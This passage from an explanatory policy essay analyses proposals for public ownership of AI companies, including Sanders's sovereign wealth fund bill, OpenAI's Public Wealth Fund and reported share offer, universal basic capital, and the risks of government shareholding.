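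But the commissioners would have a lot of discretion. The bill directs them to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, without ranking these goals. They would also place as many representatives as possible on each company's board, and these representatives could pursue the goals even at the expense of profits. If a company wanted to replace a thousand workers with a polluting data center, the commission could cite worker welfare to oppose the plan or solvency to support it. Each group that cared about the outcome could base an argument on one of the goals, so it would have a reason to pay for lobbying.

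Half of the votes would usually be enough to win, because the other shareholders could block the fund only if nearly all of them voted the same way.

### Thresholds, new shares and the courts

A company would owe the tax if it took in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, computing hardware, AI services or advanced robotics. As with Brazil's population brackets, a small difference near the threshold would be worth a lot of money. Suppose a company is worth $4 billion and takes in just over $200 million a year from these sources. An exemption would save its owners $2 billion and cost each American only about $6.

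Officials would also help decide which AI services count. To count, a service must involve a model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a threshold the treasury secretary would adjust every year. Companies that do much besides AI would have 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest, so the definition of an AI business could be worth billions to them.

Sanders describes the tax as a one-time transfer, but the U.S. Senate bill also applies it to shares that companies issue later, including shares for employees. This stops a company from reducing the fund's percentage by issuing shares to other people, but it would also make raising money by selling shares very expensive. Suppose the fund and private shareholders each own half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company sells $10 billion of new shares to investors. It must give the fund the same number for free. The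 company is now worth $110 billion, of which the fund owns $55 billion and the new investors $10 billion. The original private owners are left with $45 billion, $5 billion less than before. They would probably prefer the company to borrow, which the tax doesn't cover, but the debt would make it more likely to fail in a downturn.

The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a briefing for legislators, says that companies or their shareholders may challenge the law as unconstitutional. They would probably argue that it takes private property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires, and the government would reply that it is a tax. OpenAI's owners alone would have $426 billion at stake. Spending 1 percent of that on lawyers and lobbyists would take $4.3 billion, about four-fifths of what all organizations reported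 spending on federal lobbying in 2025.

The bill seems unlikely to pass soon. Sanders introduced it on June 18, 2026, and it went to a committee the same day. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) records no progress since. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though Sanders could reintroduce it.

### OpenAI's fund and its reported offer

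OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and in other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The fund's wider range of assets would make it less dependent than Sanders's fund on the share prices of a few AI companies. OpenAI described the paper's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory."

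The paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out how to provide the fund's first assets. Gardels notes in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has elsewhere suggested an annual tax of 2.5 percent of the market value of large companies, payable in shares. If companies issued new shares to pay it, the fund would own about 22 percent of each after 10 years and half after 28 years. Owners would have less to fight over at the start than if half were transferred immediately, but they would have 28 years to lobby for repeal.

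Altman has also reportedly discussed a smaller and quicker transfer with the Trump administration, in which each leading American AI developer would give 5 percent of its shares to a fund modeled on Alaska's. OpenAI's contribution would be worth about $42.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Paying out 5 percent of that each year would give each American about $6 annually.

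The news came days after Washington delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The delay can't have prompted the talks, which had been going on for more than a year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. But giving shares to a government that can delay its products could still be a way for OpenAI to seek better treatment. Even if OpenAI has no such motive, the government would have "a vested interest" in decisions about limiting the company's releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

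Who would control the shares and who would receive the dividends is still undecided. The shares could go into Trump accounts, the government's investment accounts for children, which would bring the plan closer to universal basic capital. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) reports that the administration would probably have to get permission from Congress to hold the shares or use a government-affiliated body. The Congressional Research Service noted in August that the White House had released no details as of July, and the two sides do not appear to have announced an agreement since.

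### Shares that people cannot sell

Universal basic capital would avoid many of the yearly decisions that a public fund requires. A person with $400,000 in shares that return 5 percent would receive $20,000 a year without waiting for a budget. The payment would also grow with the capital stock, so legislators would not have to choose an index for adjusting it. In one proposal that Growiec and colleagues describe, large companies would transfer part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to citizens. The companies' contributions could depend on their domestic sales, to give them less reason to move abroad.

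Growiec and colleagues argue that people should not be able to transfer their holdings or accumulate more, because otherwise the effect on inequality "would collapse". If the holders of 2 percent of the remaining shares sold them each year to a small group of investors, that group would own 45 percent of the shares after 30 years. The sellers would need transfers again, and politicians would have to decide how much to give them. A ban on sales would also have to cover loans against future dividends, since a person who pledged all their dividends to a lender would be no better off than one who had sold.

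These limits prevent people from selling their shares in a badly run company, so a diversified fund would suit them better than shares in one AI developer. Newcomers also need shares. If holdings return to a common pool when people die, the pool can supply newborns as long as the population is stable. If the population grows, the government must buy more shares or reduce everyone's holding, and citizens can again argue over whether immigrants should qualify.

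Existing holders would probably be safer than people who lost membership in Kuwait or in some American tribes, because courts tend to protect property more firmly than future payments. But a holding that nobody can sell or leave to their children looks like a pension, and courts might treat it as one.

Even secure ownership does not guarantee an income. Suppose a person keeps every share in a holding that pays $20,000 a year:

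- Legislators tax dividends at 25 percent, which leaves $15,000.
- The companies give insiders new shares equal to a quarter of those that already exist. Each old share now earns a fifth less, which reduces the income to $12,000.
- Regulators let the companies pay a quarter of their profits in license fees to a business that the insiders own, which leaves $9,000.

Voting rights would help citizens resist the last two changes, but each person would have little reason to study company accounts. Citizens could let a professional manager vote for them, though companies would then lobby the manager.

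Trammell and Ho also consider a more extreme way to protect citizens, giving each of them a switch that can shut down some of the machines. The switches would replace workers' current power to strike. Trammell and Ho describe the idea mainly to illustrate direct control and acknowledge that it could be extremely dangerous. Using the switches would also be wasteful, since shutting down a tenth of the economy's machines for a month would lose about 0.8 percent of a year's output.

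### Should the government be a shareholder?

The federal government already owns parts of several companies. The Congressional Research Service lists an $8.9 billion investment in the chipmaker Intel and $2 billion for nine quantum computing companies. The government also required a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, with special rights over major decisions, before approving the company's sale to a Japanese competitor.

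Critics fear that officials will use such stakes to help their friends. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* gives the fear of cronyism as one reason the United States has usually avoided owning companies, though it adds that it seems fair for taxpayers to profit when they take a risk. One critic quoted in The Daily Signal's *America, the Hedge Fund* (2026) said nothing would stop a later administration from using the stakes to get the outcomes it wanted. The American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* argues that stakes in the leading AI companies would also encourage the government to protect those companies from competition.

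The government profits from successful companies even without owning shares. At a federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, it receives 21 cents of each extra dollar of taxable profit. A 5 percent stake would entitle it to about 4 cents more, and a 50 percent stake to about 40 cents more. A small stake would add little to the government's existing financial reason to prefer lax rules. The government can also create a conflict of interest without a stake, as when it reportedly let Nvidia and AMD export chips after they agreed to share the revenue with it.

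Owning shares gives the government a new reason to favor particular companies. If $1 billion of taxable profit moves from an established company to a new American rival, the government collects $210 million in tax either way. But if it owns half of the established company and none of the rival, its share of after-tax profit falls by $395 million. Sanders's bill would remove this bias between large AI companies by taking half of each, but the government would still gain when those companies beat smaller or foreign competitors.

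Supporters reply that leaving the shares in private hands would not keep politics out of AI. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders says the alternative to public ownership is a future that a few billionaires control. He wants the government to use its votes and board seats to block decisions that harm the public. Trammell and Ho also mention the risk that the wealthiest people could use their control of capital to gain undue political influence.

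Evidence that campaign contributions rarely change votes in Congress makes this danger look smaller today, but that evidence comes from an economy in which most voters still earn wages. Taking half of the owners' shares would reduce their wealth, but they could still pay for a lot of lobbying with the other half, and they would have a powerful new commission to lobby.

The case against government ownership is strongest when officials negotiate stakes company by company, as they have with Intel and U.S. Steel, because each deal gives them something to trade. A fund that held small non-voting stakes in thousands of companies would give them much less to trade. It would still pay dividends, but it would not provide the influence over AI companies that Sanders considers one of the main reasons to have a fund.
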